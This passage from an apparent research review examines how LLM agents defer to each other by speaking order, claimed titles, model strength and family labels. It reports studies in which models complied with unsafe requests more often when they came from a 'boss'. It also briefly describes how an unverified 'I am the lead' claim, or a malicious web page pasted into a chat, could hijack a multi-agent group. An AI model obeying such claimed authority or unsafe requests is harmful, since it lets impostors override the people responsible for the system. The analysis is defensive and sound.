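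The same customers showed little preference for businesses near the top of the search results. When three identical businesses differed only in their place on the list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. The small Qwen3-4B favoured the third, choosing it in 57 percent of restaurant searches and 67 percent of contractor searches. The stronger models could therefore treat options fairly evenly when they saw the whole list at once. They probably prefer early proposals because they stop as soon as an offer looks acceptable, without considering later ones.

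Newer models also settle quickly. In *PrefBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus had several rounds to negotiate a price. Each ended at least 7,408 of 7,500 negotiations in the first round, although they were instructed not to aim only for immediate acceptance. They reached a deal in more than 99 percent of negotiations but earned far less than a simple rule that made gradual concessions.

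First offers can also pull the final price toward them when agents do bargain. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), which tested GPT and Gemini models, a camera generally sold for more when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and for less when the buyer made the first offer. However, speaking first does not always lead to a better outcome. In the scheduling task of *CalBench* (2026), the first speaker often set the terms by proposing or ruling out times, but first and later speakers ended up with almost the same extra cost over the best possible schedule, 1.84 and 1.86. Speaking order mainly affected how much private information agents exposed.

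Tests with lists show how to separate a preference for a position from a preference for the item listed there. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between pairs of hotels and showed every pair in both orders. A statistical model then estimated how much each hotel feature affected the choice, with a separate term for being listed first. Five small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, chose the first hotel at least 88 percent of the time, whatever it offered. The choices of the other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, depended on the hotels' features, though some of these models still favored one position.

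Position matters most when nothing else separates the options. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose between tools with identical descriptions, and the tool listed first had a share about 72 percentage points higher, though Claude preferred the second. Since neither tool was a worse choice, these figures provide little evidence about whether agents would choose a bad answer because of its position.

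### Separating the effects in a particular group

A reader can test a group's response to order with two agents, A and B, and a third agent that reads their messages and decides:

1. Ask A and B each question alone and save their messages. Keep the questions on which they disagree.
2. Show both saved messages to the deciding agent, once with A's first and once with B's first.
3. Start again with fresh contexts. Let A answer, let B read A's message before answering, and show the deciding agent both messages in that order. Then repeat with B speaking first.
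4. In every version, count how often the decision matches the answer that A gave alone, and how often it matches B's.

The saved messages in step 2 stay the same, so any difference between the two orders comes from their position. Step 3 adds the effect of committing first. Suppose that the decision always matches one of the two saved answers, and that A's answer wins this often:

| | A first | A last |
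|---|---|---|
| Both answered alone | 56% | 64% |
| The later speaker read the earlier message | 70% | 50% |

A wins 60 percent of the time on average in both rows, which measures its influence apart from order. Position alone favours the last message by 8 points, but in the conversation A does 20 points better by speaking first. The advantage of committing first must therefore outweigh the disadvantage of the earlier position. Committing first raises A's share from 56 to 70 percent, and when B commits first, A's share falls from 64 to 50 percent. An experimenter who had only let A speak first would have overestimated A's influence by 10 points.

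With more than two agents, each one should take every position equally often. Three agents have only six orders, so an experimenter can run them all. In larger groups, drawing orders at random is better than moving everyone up one place each time, because rotation would leave most agents speaking after the same neighbour. A regression like Kireyev's can then estimate a separate effect for each agent and each position.

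The experimenter should also compare the deciding agent's accuracy in both rows. If it is the same, speaking in turn has changed whose answer wins without making the group less accurate. If it is lower when B has read A's message, the experimenter should check whether B abandoned correct answers it had given alone.

For agents that receive offers one at a time, the matching control is to hold back every offer until all have arrived, then show them together in random order. If the preference for the first offer disappears, the agent was stopping too early, and a rule that makes it wait should help. If the preference remains, waiting won't be enough.

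## Testing the effect of rank and claimed authority

A title such as "senior expert" can influence an agent as evidence that the holder is good at the task, or as a sign that the holder has the right to decide. Experiments often don't separate these effects. They also rarely test titles that a peer claims for itself. In most, the title comes from the experimenter's prompt, and models learn in training to give such prompts weight.

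### Senior and junior copies of one model

In Barkett's film-review experiment, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano titled "junior trainee" deferred 35 percentage points more often than a copy titled "senior expert and team leader". Each agent learned its own rank from its system prompt, and a later message listed its partner's education, experience, achievements, institution and expertise. Because the agents knew their own ranks before rating anything, the ranks may have changed how often the two copies disagreed. That can't explain the gap between senior and junior, though, since both members of a pair face the same disagreements.

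Credentials alone had a much smaller effect. In a pilot, Barkett described the agents' qualifications without naming a leader, and the gap in deference was 6 percentage points (p = 0.23). That p-value implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the true gap could have been from slightly below zero to about 16 points, but it was probably not as large as 35 points. For the main experiment, Barkett added the roles of leader and trainee and stated whose judgement took precedence.

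Barkett concludes that models respond to instructions about authority more than to social signals. The result fits the explanation that agents obey wording, because an agent whose prompt gives precedence to its partner's judgement is following instructions when it defers. But the new prompt introduced the titles at the same time as the right to decide, so we can't tell what effect the titles would have had alone. Barkett also concludes that models, unlike people, don't carry prestige from one field to another, but no condition tested this because every title concerned skill at the task itself.

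### Whether capability outweighs rank

Barkett also paired GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and concluded that differences in capability matter more than rank. The table shows how often each agent deferred, over about 500 trials per condition. The first agent always ran on GPT-4.1 nano.

| Second agent | Ranks | First agent deferred | Second agent deferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
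| GPT-4.1 nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% | 35.1 points |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40.5 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% | 2.2 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None given | 75.8% | 75.4% | −0.4 points |

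The claim relies on the second agent's deference rate. With equal ranks, this rate was 77.9 percent when the second agent was GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 44.1 percent when it was another copy of GPT-4.1 nano. But the first agent, GPT-4.1 nano, is supposedly the stronger model, and its rate rose by almost as much, from 42.5 to 75.7 percent. The two models revised toward each other, and neither led. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had been deferring to a better judge, GPT-4.1 nano should have deferred less often than it did.

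A simpler explanation is that two different models disagree more often than two copies of one model. Barkett's rates include trials in which the agents agreed, so more frequent disagreement would raise them. Suppose every agent moved toward its partner in 80 percent of disagreements. The equal-rank results would then follow if identical pairs disagreed in 54 percent of trials and mixed pairs in 96 percent. Barkett does not report how often either kind of pair disagreed.

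The agents also had little information about each other's ability. The prompts never named the partner's model, and each pair met only once, so a single number was the only direct sign of a partner's skill. Barkett compared the models by technical specifications, such as how much text each can take in, but did not report which one rated the reviews more accurately.

Rank still affected GPT-4.1 nano in the mixed pairs. Calling it senior cut its deference from 75.7 to 37.1 percent. Calling it junior barely changed the rate, which was 77.1 percent, perhaps because it was already deferring in most disagreements. GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred in 74 to 78 percent of trials whatever its title. Barkett takes this to mean that a title can't override a difference in ability, but titles may not affect GPT-3.5 Turbo at all. Barkett could have tested this with a senior and a junior agent both running on GPT-3.5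 Turbo, but did not include such a pair.

### Titled agents that hold their position

With either partner, the senior title made GPT-4.1 nano harder to persuade. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, found a similar tendency in longer conversations, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Two agents took turns discussing which of two pieces of writing was better, a question without an agreed answer. The first speaker had the role "General Public", and the second had one of nine titles, such as judge, leader or expert. The prompts were otherwise the same, so no title gave its holder the right to decide. The researchers asked the first speaker for its preference after turns 1, 4, 8 and 12, and compared it with the preference the second speaker had given after turn 2.

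Giving an agent a title may also change how it argues. To isolate the label's effect, Choi and colleagues took conversations between two "General Public" agents, changed only the second speaker's label, and collected the preferences again. The table shows how often the two agents agreed on one set of 80 comparisons.

| Second speaker's label | GPT-4o, turn 1 | GPT-4o, turn 4 | DeepSeek R1, turn 1 | DeepSeek R1, turn 4 |
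|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Public | 91.3% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| Judge | 53.8% | 62.5% | 87.5% | 98.8% |
| Leader | 70.0% | 75.0% | 81.3% | 100% |
| Expert | 65.0% | 70.0% | 85.0% | 98.8% |

The figures for turn 1 compare the first speaker's opening preference with the second speaker's response, so a high figure suggests the second speaker went along with the first. GPT-4o went along much less often when it had a title. Choi and colleagues conclude that titled agents gain influence by keeping their positions while ordinary agents adapt.

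The evidence that titled agents keep their positions is stronger than the evidence that other agents then follow them. By turn 4, GPT-4o in the ordinary role had moved 5 to 9 points toward the three titled partners in the table and 7.5 points toward an untitled one. DeepSeek R1 moved further toward titled partners, but it ended up agreeing with nearly everyone, so it moved further only because it had started further away. On a second set of 60 comparisons, having a title did not make DeepSeek R1 more independent. It agreed with the first speaker's opening preference in 86.7 percent of cases without a title and in 85 to 91.7 percent with one.

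An agent with a title had little influence unless it preferred one text to the other. In the free conversations, titled agents running on GPT-4o gave both texts the same score in 12 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the title and the texts. The other agent then tended to move away from the tie. When the titled agent preferred one text, agreement with that agent rose by an average of 29 to 36 points by turn 4.

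Choi and colleagues also sorted the titles by French and Raven's sources of power, and report that formal positions had less influence than respect or expertise. In GPT-4o's free conversations about the 80 comparisons, agreement rose by about 2 percentage points for the formal titles and about 8 for the others. That difference amounts to only about five conversations, and the sorting is debatable because it puts "supervisor" under personal respect.

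### Bosses and subordinates

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested whether rank also makes agents do things they should refuse. They had six models play 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous-chef. One agent, sometimes the boss and sometimes the subordinate, either tried to change the other's mind or made an unsafe request. GPT-5 judged whether the attempt had worked, and people agreed with its verdicts about 80 percent of the time.

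| Model | Persuaded by a subordinate | Persuaded by a boss | Complied with a subordinate | Complied with a boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

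Bosses were more persuasive with every model and got more compliance with unsafe requests, but only by 1.6 to 6.4 points for persuasion and 2.0 to 3.7 points for compliance. The compliance gap is more worrying than its size suggests, because models should almost never comply with unsafe requests. GPT-5 complied over 40 percent more often when the request came from a boss. The persuasion gap was smaller in the larger models of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Training on human preferences did not significantly change either gap in the two models the researchers checked, so this deference, like much of sycophancy, may arise earlier in training.

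In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini gives the social-imitation account of the gaps, that models copy the dynamics of real conversations. Role-play is a narrower possibility, since an agent told to play a teacher talking to a principal may give way to make its performance convincing. The bosses may also have argued differently. In the researchers' separate test of collaborative conversations, higher-ranking speakers running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 said "I" less and "we" more. The persuasion experiment never kept the messages fixed while swapping the ranks, so it can't separate the effect of a speaker's title from the effect of what the speaker wrote.

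Vijjini and colleagues also described the effect to the agents and told them not to show it. This cut GPT-5's persuasion gap from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2, but it also made GPT-5 almost impossible to persuade. Subordinates succeeded in 1.6 percent of attempts and bosses in 1.8 percent. Compliance with unsafe requests also fell almost to zero, so such an instruction is useful against them, but it would be a bad way to make a group listen to its members more fairly.

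### Expert labels attached to an answer

Titles had much larger effects in a test of medical knowledge. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B questions from a medical licensing exam, each followed by a one-line hint. The hint gave the same wrong answer every time, but attributed it to a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The physician's hint misled the models most and the first-year student's misled them least. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, accuracy with the physician's hint fell to 15 percent for Llama, 29 percent for Qwen and 34 percent for Gemma.

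These titles carried no right to decide, so the idea that agents only obey orders doesn't explain the result well. The task may explain why credentials mattered so much more here than in Barkett's pilot. A physician probably knows more medicine than a first-year student, but a qualification is little help in judging whether a film review deserves 0.7 or 0.8. The wording may have contributed too, because a line labelled "Hint" usually contains help.

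Some of this deference is reasonable. On their own, the models answered roughly 60 percent of the questions correctly. If physicians do better than that, a model that can't tell which questions it knows should switch to the physician's answer. The experiment shows that a false label can mislead models, but it can't show that they give real physicians too much weight.

A language model computes its answer in successive layers, and Joswin and colleagues also estimated which answer the models favoured at each layer. The physician's hint had little visible effect until a late layer, where the hinted answer overtook the correct one. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to identify the correct answer from the model's internal activity on questions without hints. When they applied the probes to questions on which the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, accuracy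 fell after that layer from above 90 percent to about 5 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

They interpret this as the hint erasing the model's knowledge. But the probes may have learned to detect which letter the model was about to choose, and the hint changed that letter. One of their examples supports this simpler explanation. When Gemma reasoned aloud about a patient with diabetes, it worked out the correct laboratory values and then chose the physician's option, which contradicted them, so at least in that case the knowledge was still available.

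Joswin and colleagues found no single "trust this person" signal that a developer could turn down inside a model. They could reproduce 63 to 82 percent of the changed answers by adding the internal change that the hint had caused on the same question, but adding the average change across questions worked no better than adding a random one.

Other experiments suggest that models respond to a source's expertise rather than to whether it is human. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, 900 yes-or-no questions. The prompt stated that up to nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer, which was right half the time. In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The table shows how often the models followed nine sources that were wrong, and which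 source they sided with when the disagreement changed their answer.

| Questions | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong models | Changes toward an expert over a model | Changes toward a friend over a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91.2% | 39.8% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 37.9% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81.3% | 27.9% |

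Nine friends had about as much influence as nine models, but in a direct conflict the models favoured another model over a friend. The last two columns cover few cases, because the models changed their answers on only 4 to 13 percent of questions in that experiment. Bajaj and Tiganj did not include a language model described as an expert, so we can't tell whether a human expert would have more influence than a specialist model with the same reputation.

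### Why some experiments find no effect of rank

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) seems to contradict these results. YS had groups of 20 agents discuss 100 policies, such as a return to the office. Sixteen agents in each group privately opposed the policy. The authority behind the policy had five levels, from a few people mentioning it casually to a mandate from a chief executive or government. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 80 to 88 percent of the dissenters made neutral or supportive statements in public, with the highest figure at the weakest level of authority. A pooled test found differences between the levels (p = 0.005), but they followed no consistent order and were not significant in six of the eight models.

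The design could easily hide an effect of authority. Each policy appeared at only one level, so comparing levels also means comparing different policies. YS used GPT-5.4 to write most of the scenarios and told it to give dissent bad social consequences at every level, which may have made even the weak authorities fairly strong. The prompts also told dissenters to fit in and described apparent support for the policy. Without those two parts, conformity still ranged from 52 to 92 percent across models, so they don't fully explain it. But in the main experiment, conformity was so high that authority had little room to increase it.

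The task was also different, since a chief executive who endorses a policy isn't offering evidence about a factual question, and the agents weren't deciding whether to accept a titled peer's answer. The result therefore doesn't show that agents ignore titles. A better test would present the same policy at all five levels and remove the instruction to fit in.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes another null result, in which models agreed with users' wrong opinions whatever expertise the users claimed. Opinions introduced with "I believe" won much more agreement than those introduced with "They believe". Joswin and colleagues point out that this experiment put the claim of authority before the question, while their own put it after. Position had some effect in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), where moving an authority's wrong claim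 from the beginning of the prompt to the end increased deference in all five models, by 2.6 to 9.9 points.

But a general increase of that size can't explain why expertise mattered greatly in one experiment and hardly at all in the other. The identity of the speaker may explain more. If models already tend to agree with users, a claim of expertise can't increase that agreement much. They agree less readily with a third party's answer, so labelling it as an expert's can have a larger effect. On this reading, users' titles made little difference because the models followed users without titles too, not because they were sceptical of the titles.

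### Developers' rules on messages from other agents

Under AI companies' rules, a message's authority depends mainly on where it appears in the input, so a title written in its text should not add any. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the application sets a message's role and the model writes only its content. A peer that signs a message "team lead" therefore does not change the message's role.

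If a developer tells workers to follow the planner's assignments, the planner's authority comes from that instruction rather than from its title. Under the Spec, models also should not let a lower-ranking message change how they interpret higher-ranking rules, even if the message contains a command or a moral appeal.

Under the Spec, when two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one normally replaces the earlier one. If an application wrongly pastes conflicting orders from two peers into user messages as plain text, a model that follows the Spec will therefore tend to obey the peer whose message came last, whatever titles the two have.

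Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, operators and end users. A peer agent doesn't become a principal by calling itself a manager. The commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* summarises the approach as following instructions only from principals and trusting information only from trusted sources. It also raises the concern that the constitution may make it too easy to impersonate an Anthropic developer. Agents face the same problem with each other whenever a message's text is the only evidence of who sent it.

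### What an unverified title is worth

An unverified title should give an agent no authority, because any agent can claim one. If writing "I am the lead" were enough to gain authority, a confused agent could take over a group with one sentence. So could whoever wrote a malicious web page, if an agent copied the page's text into the chat.

A title that an agent gives itself is usually worthless as evidence of skill. Suppose half of the possible peers are good at a task, and 90 percent of both the good and the bad ones call themselves experts. A self-described expert then has a 50 percent chance of being good, the same as any other peer. Now suppose a program checks past results and gives the title to 90 percent of the good peers and 5 percent of the bad ones. A peer with the title then has about a 95 percent chance of being good.

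Titles that developers assign need more care, because a title can give an agent the right to decide without giving other agents a reason to believe what it says. If a developer calls one of two identical copies "senior" and gives it the final decision, the other copy should carry out its plan. But the other copy has no reason to think the senior copy's answer is more likely to be right, and it can say so while complying.

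| Where the title comes from | Weight as evidence | Authority to give orders |
|---|---|---|
| The peer claims it in a message | None, if any peer could claim it | None |
| A developer assigns it to one of two identical copies | None | Whatever the developer grants |
| A developer uses it to describe a real difference, such as access to test data | As much as the difference justifies | Whatever the developer grants |
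| A program awards it for past accuracy | As much as the record supports | Whatever the developer grants |

A developer can test an agent by showing it the same answer and reason from each of these sources, and once from a source with no title. When the agent reports what it believes, it should treat the first two sources like the untitled one. If its answer shifts more toward a self-described expert's than toward the untitled source's, the harness should remove such descriptions or replace them with a sender label that peers can't edit. If its answer shifts more toward that of the copy the developer called senior, the developer should state in the prompt what the senior copy may decide and add that its rank isn't evidence that it's accurate.

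## Testing the effect of model strength and model family

Developers often combine an expensive model with several cheaper ones and hope that the group will follow the stronger model when its members disagree. In Barkett's mixed pairs, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred to each other about equally often, so there was little sign of this. But counting the stronger model's wins would not show whether the other agents defer to it, because a stronger model is right more often and should win most disagreements even if the others respond only to good arguments.

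### Separating strength from being right

An experimenter can separate the two by deciding which side each model argues:

1. Take questions with known answers and choose one plausible wrong answer to each.
2. Have the stronger model argue for the right answer on half of the questions and for the wrong answer on the other half. The weaker model takes the opposite side each time.
3. Call the speakers A and B at random, so that neither model's name appears.
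4. Record which of the two answers the group adopts.

Suppose the stronger model wins 80 percent of debates when it has the right answer and 40 percent when it has the wrong one. If it is right in half of the debates, it wins 60 percent overall, and the 10 points above an even split come from strength alone. In an ordinary group, the same model might be right in three-quarters of disagreements. It would then win 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 percent of them, and half of its 20-point lead would come from being right more often.

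The design assumes that both models argue equally hard for either side, which recent models often don't. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-4.1 mini as the listener in every test that needed one. The models' persuasion ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with their general capability when the task was to change the listener's opinion on a debatable claim, but −0.57 when the task was to argue for a false fact.

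The main reason was that the more capable models often declined to argue for falsehoods. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim instead of supporting it in 64 percent of its paragraphs. Claude Fable 5.1 declined in 84 percent, either openly or by writing a correction. When GPT-5.6 Sol did support the claim, it convinced the listener 91 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the median model. That rate may overstate how persuasive it is, because it may have supported mainly the more believable claims. Still, an experimenter should check that a model argued its assigned side before counting a defeat against it.

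Which of the five most capable models looked most persuasive depended on the test, and the rankings from different tests had an average correlation of zero. Maritaca AI's *Persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that the stronger model wins in long conversations, but it measured how often models gave in to requests they had first refused, which is weak evidence that their beliefs changed.

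### Influence when no answer is right

Another way to separate strength from correctness is to use a task with no right answer. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, 24 agents had to choose among meaningless five-letter labels. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker gave one label, and a randomly chosen listener added it to a memory of the last 20 labels it had heard. The prompt neither asked the agents to agree nor told them anything about each other. At the start, each agent's memory contained only the label assigned to its model, so the label the whole group eventually adopted showed which model had prevailed.

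The experimenters mixed a strong, a medium and a weak model from each of seven families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini. In every family the strong model's label won most often, followed by the medium model's, then the weak model's. When they used only two models, with 12 agents each, the larger one won 67 percent of games in the GPT-5 and Gemma 4 families, 81 percent in Claude 5 and 83 percent in Qwen 3.5. Three models of about 30 billion parameters from different families won 39, 36 and 25 percent of their games, fairly close to the 33 percent expected by chance. The advantage therefore seems to depend more on a gap in capability than on the model family.

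The proposed explanation is that stronger models repeat what is already in their memory more consistently. If 60 percent of an agent's memory is one label, the agent may say that label 60 percent of the time or nearly always. The experimenters summarise this tendency in a number *w*, the model's *assertion strength*, and describe the group by

d*x*ₖ/dτ = *x*ₖ(*w*ₖ*x*ₖ − Σₗ *w*ₗ*x*ₗ²),

where *x*ₖ is how often the group says label *k*, *w*ₖ is the assertion strength of the model that started with it, and τ is time. With two labels, the first one spreads whenever *w*₁*x*₁ is greater than *w*₂*x*₂.

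The estimated strengths were 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model and 2.52 for the smallest. If only these two played, the larger model's label would spread whenever its starting share was above 2.52/(3.44 + 2.52), or 42 percent. With equal numbers of agents, it starts at 50 percent, so a modest difference in consistency is enough for the group to adopt it. Real games are noisier than the equation, and the larger model sometimes loses.

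This kind of influence resembles stubbornness more than persuasion, because the agents gave no reasons. It matters most when agents have to settle on a file format or naming scheme, where almost any shared choice will do. The result doesn't show that a weaker model will abandon a correct answer it has good evidence for.

### Persuading and being persuaded

One model may prevail over another because it is more persuasive or because the other is easier to persuade. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately by having models play both persuader and listener. The listener first rated its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5. The persuader then argued for the claim, whatever its own view, and the listener rated the claim again. The score is the change in rating as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. A listener that moves from 2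 to 4 scores (4 − 2)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67, and one that moves from 2 to 1 scores −1. A model's persuasiveness is its average score as persuader, and its susceptibility is its average score as listener.

The claims were 961 matters of opinion and 817 common false answers to factual questions. Larger models were generally more persuasive, although GPT-4o mini did about as well as some of them. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were about 30 percent more persuasive than Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model.

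Size predicted resistance to persuasion much less well. GPT-4o was over 50 percent more resistant than Llama 3.3 70B to false answers, but it yielded more than GPT-4o mini did in long conversations about opinions. Llama 3.3 70B was the easiest model to persuade with a single argument about an opinion. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model that Bozdag and colleagues added later, was the best persuader and the hardest to persuade.

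Two other experiments found a similar pattern. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models differed far more in how easily they could be persuaded about moral dilemmas than in how well they persuaded others. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was again the most persuadable of four models and moved about twice as far as the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Its compliance probably comes from something in its training rather than from its size.

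Some of that apparent compliance may come from the measure. After one discussion, Llama 3.3 70B fully supported the false claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in your stomach, but it did so because a humorous exaggeration, followed by the facts, could make learning about nutrition fun. That isn't the same as believing the claim. Bozdag and colleagues therefore also had models choose a written description of their view. For the false answers, this choice matched the numerical rating in 92 percent of cases for GPT-4o but only 69 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, so the true gap in resistance is probably smaller than the gap in their ratings.

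Bozdag and colleagues think that stronger listeners sometimes talked weaker persuaders out of their assigned claims. The listener then reported agreeing with the persuader, which had adopted the listener's view. The listener's agreement dropped when the experimenters reminded it of the original claim. An experiment that records only the listener's rating during the conversation could therefore count the stronger model as persuaded when it had actually persuaded the weaker one.

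Persuasion results also depend on the listener. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared three simulated human listeners. The two that ran on language models alone changed their beliefs even after trivial arguments, while the third, which used an explicit probability model, did not. The ranking of the persuaders changed with the listener, so a high persuasion score against one compliant model is weak evidence of how well a persuader would do against another.

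### Whether reasoning matters more than size

*Disagreements in Reasoning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that explicit reasoning affects persuasion more than model size does. The researchers had seven models try to persuade each other. Three of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan 7B, can run with or without a "thinking" mode, in which the model works through a problem in separate text before answering. The researchers tested each listener only on exam questions it had already answered correctly, with another model arguing for a wrong answer.

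Turning on the listener's thinking mode made it give way less often, by an average of 7.8 percent when the persuader sent only its argument and 29.7 percent when it also sent its thinking text. This is good evidence that reasoning helps a model resist persuasion, because the same model was tested with thinking on and off, so model size can't explain the difference. Asking ordinary models to think step by step had a similar but smaller effect. However, the persuaders were always wrong, so this test can't show whether reasoning also made the models reject good corrections, as step-by-step thinking did in Qu and colleagues' experiment.

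Weaker listeners gave way more often, while the persuader's strength made little difference. The gap between weak and strong listeners may come partly from how the researchers selected questions. Suppose a weak model can answer 40 percent of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 55 percent right, and more than a quarter of those right answers are lucky guesses. For a model that can answer 80 percent, the share is about 6 percent. There is no good reason to defend a guess, so the weak model should give way more often even if it is just as good at defending its other right answers.

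Sending the persuader's thinking text along with its argument raised its success rate from 46.3 to 65.8 percent. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the logical coherence of the reasoning, but meaningless filler of the same length raised the rate to 62.3 percent, so length alone could account for 16 of the 19.5 points. Thinking text from a different model lowered the rate to 32.4 percent, which supports the narrower conclusion that an argument is less persuasive when the reasoning sent with it doesn't fit.

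### Groups with a strong majority

If weaker models deferred to stronger ones, adding one weak model to a strong majority should do little harm. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Alone, these models scored 82.6, 55.6 and 34.0 percent on MMLU, a broad exam. Each agent answered, read the others' answers and reasoning, and revised its own answer twice. The prompts did not name the models. The table shows the percentage of questions that each group's majority vote got right before and after the debate.

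| Group | Common sense | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT-4o mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
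| 1 GPT-4o mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |

Accuracy fell in most groups with a stronger majority, but where that majority was GPT-4o mini, the losses were at most 2.2 points and could be due to chance. The group of two Llamas and one Mistral lost 7 to 8 points on every test. Three Llamas lost 3 to 4 points without any weaker partner, so Mistral's presence explains only about half of the mixed group's loss, and the rest comes from a problem Llama has in debates with its own copies.

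A lone strong model had more influence in mathematics than on MMLU. In mathematics, GPT-4o mini brought a group with two Llamas almost up to the 93.2 percent that GPT-4o mini scored alone, but on MMLU the same group stayed far below GPT-4o mini's own level. An agent can check a peer's calculation line by line but may have no way to check a claim about history. Two Mistrals lowered the group's accuracy even in mathematics, perhaps because they were too weak to recognise a correct solution.

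Wynn and colleagues also found that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two agents shared it. Telling the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers did not reduce the changes from right to wrong.

*Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that models defer to larger ones only under some conditions. Copies of one model formed no consistent hierarchy. When the experimenters rotated the answers, smaller models still usually deferred to larger ones, but larger models deferred to smaller ones more often than before. The study concludes that a model's identity may not be the only cause of deference. A larger model may often prevail partly because of the answer it holds.

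### The effect of a model's name

In the experiments so far, the agents could respond only to each other's messages. A peer's model name might also work as a status cue, as "senior" does. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested this with 12 open models and seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The prompt told the model its own family and said that some of the peers belonged to it while others were "GPT models". The experimenters then changed only the labels beside the peers' answers.

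Models switched from their own answers to their peers' in 13.3 percent of trials without labels, 16.4 percent when the labels named the models' own family, and 6.9 percent when the labels were "GPT". The increase from 13.3 to 16.4 percent was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), mainly because of Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed in 40.8 percent of trials without labels and less often with any label. The increase is significant when that model is excluded.

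If the models had treated "GPT" as a sign of skill, they should have followed those peers more often, but they followed them less often. Meaningless labels had an even larger effect. Models assigned to "Group Blue" followed blue peers in 16.4 percent of trials and green peers in 4.2 percent. The models therefore seem to use a family name mainly to tell which peers belong to their own group. GPT was the only outside family that Soffer and colleagues named, so another name might have a different effect.

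They also added an eighth peer who gave the right answer. In Asch's experiments, such an ally greatly reduced conformity. Among the models, an ally from the majority's group made almost no difference. When the wrong majority shared the model's group label and the ally had the other one, conformity rose from 16.7 to 21.4 percent, averaged over labels for family, colour and whether a peer was an AI or a human. In a team that mixes models from several companies, a correct objection could therefore increase conformity to the wrong answer because of the label on the model that raised it.

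Reasoning before answering removed most of these effects. It halved conformity to 6.7 percent when there were no labels, and reduced the average gap between conformity to own-group and other-group majorities from 9.1 to 2.5 points. Developers who use fast models without reasoning can avoid the problem by leaving model names out of the messages.

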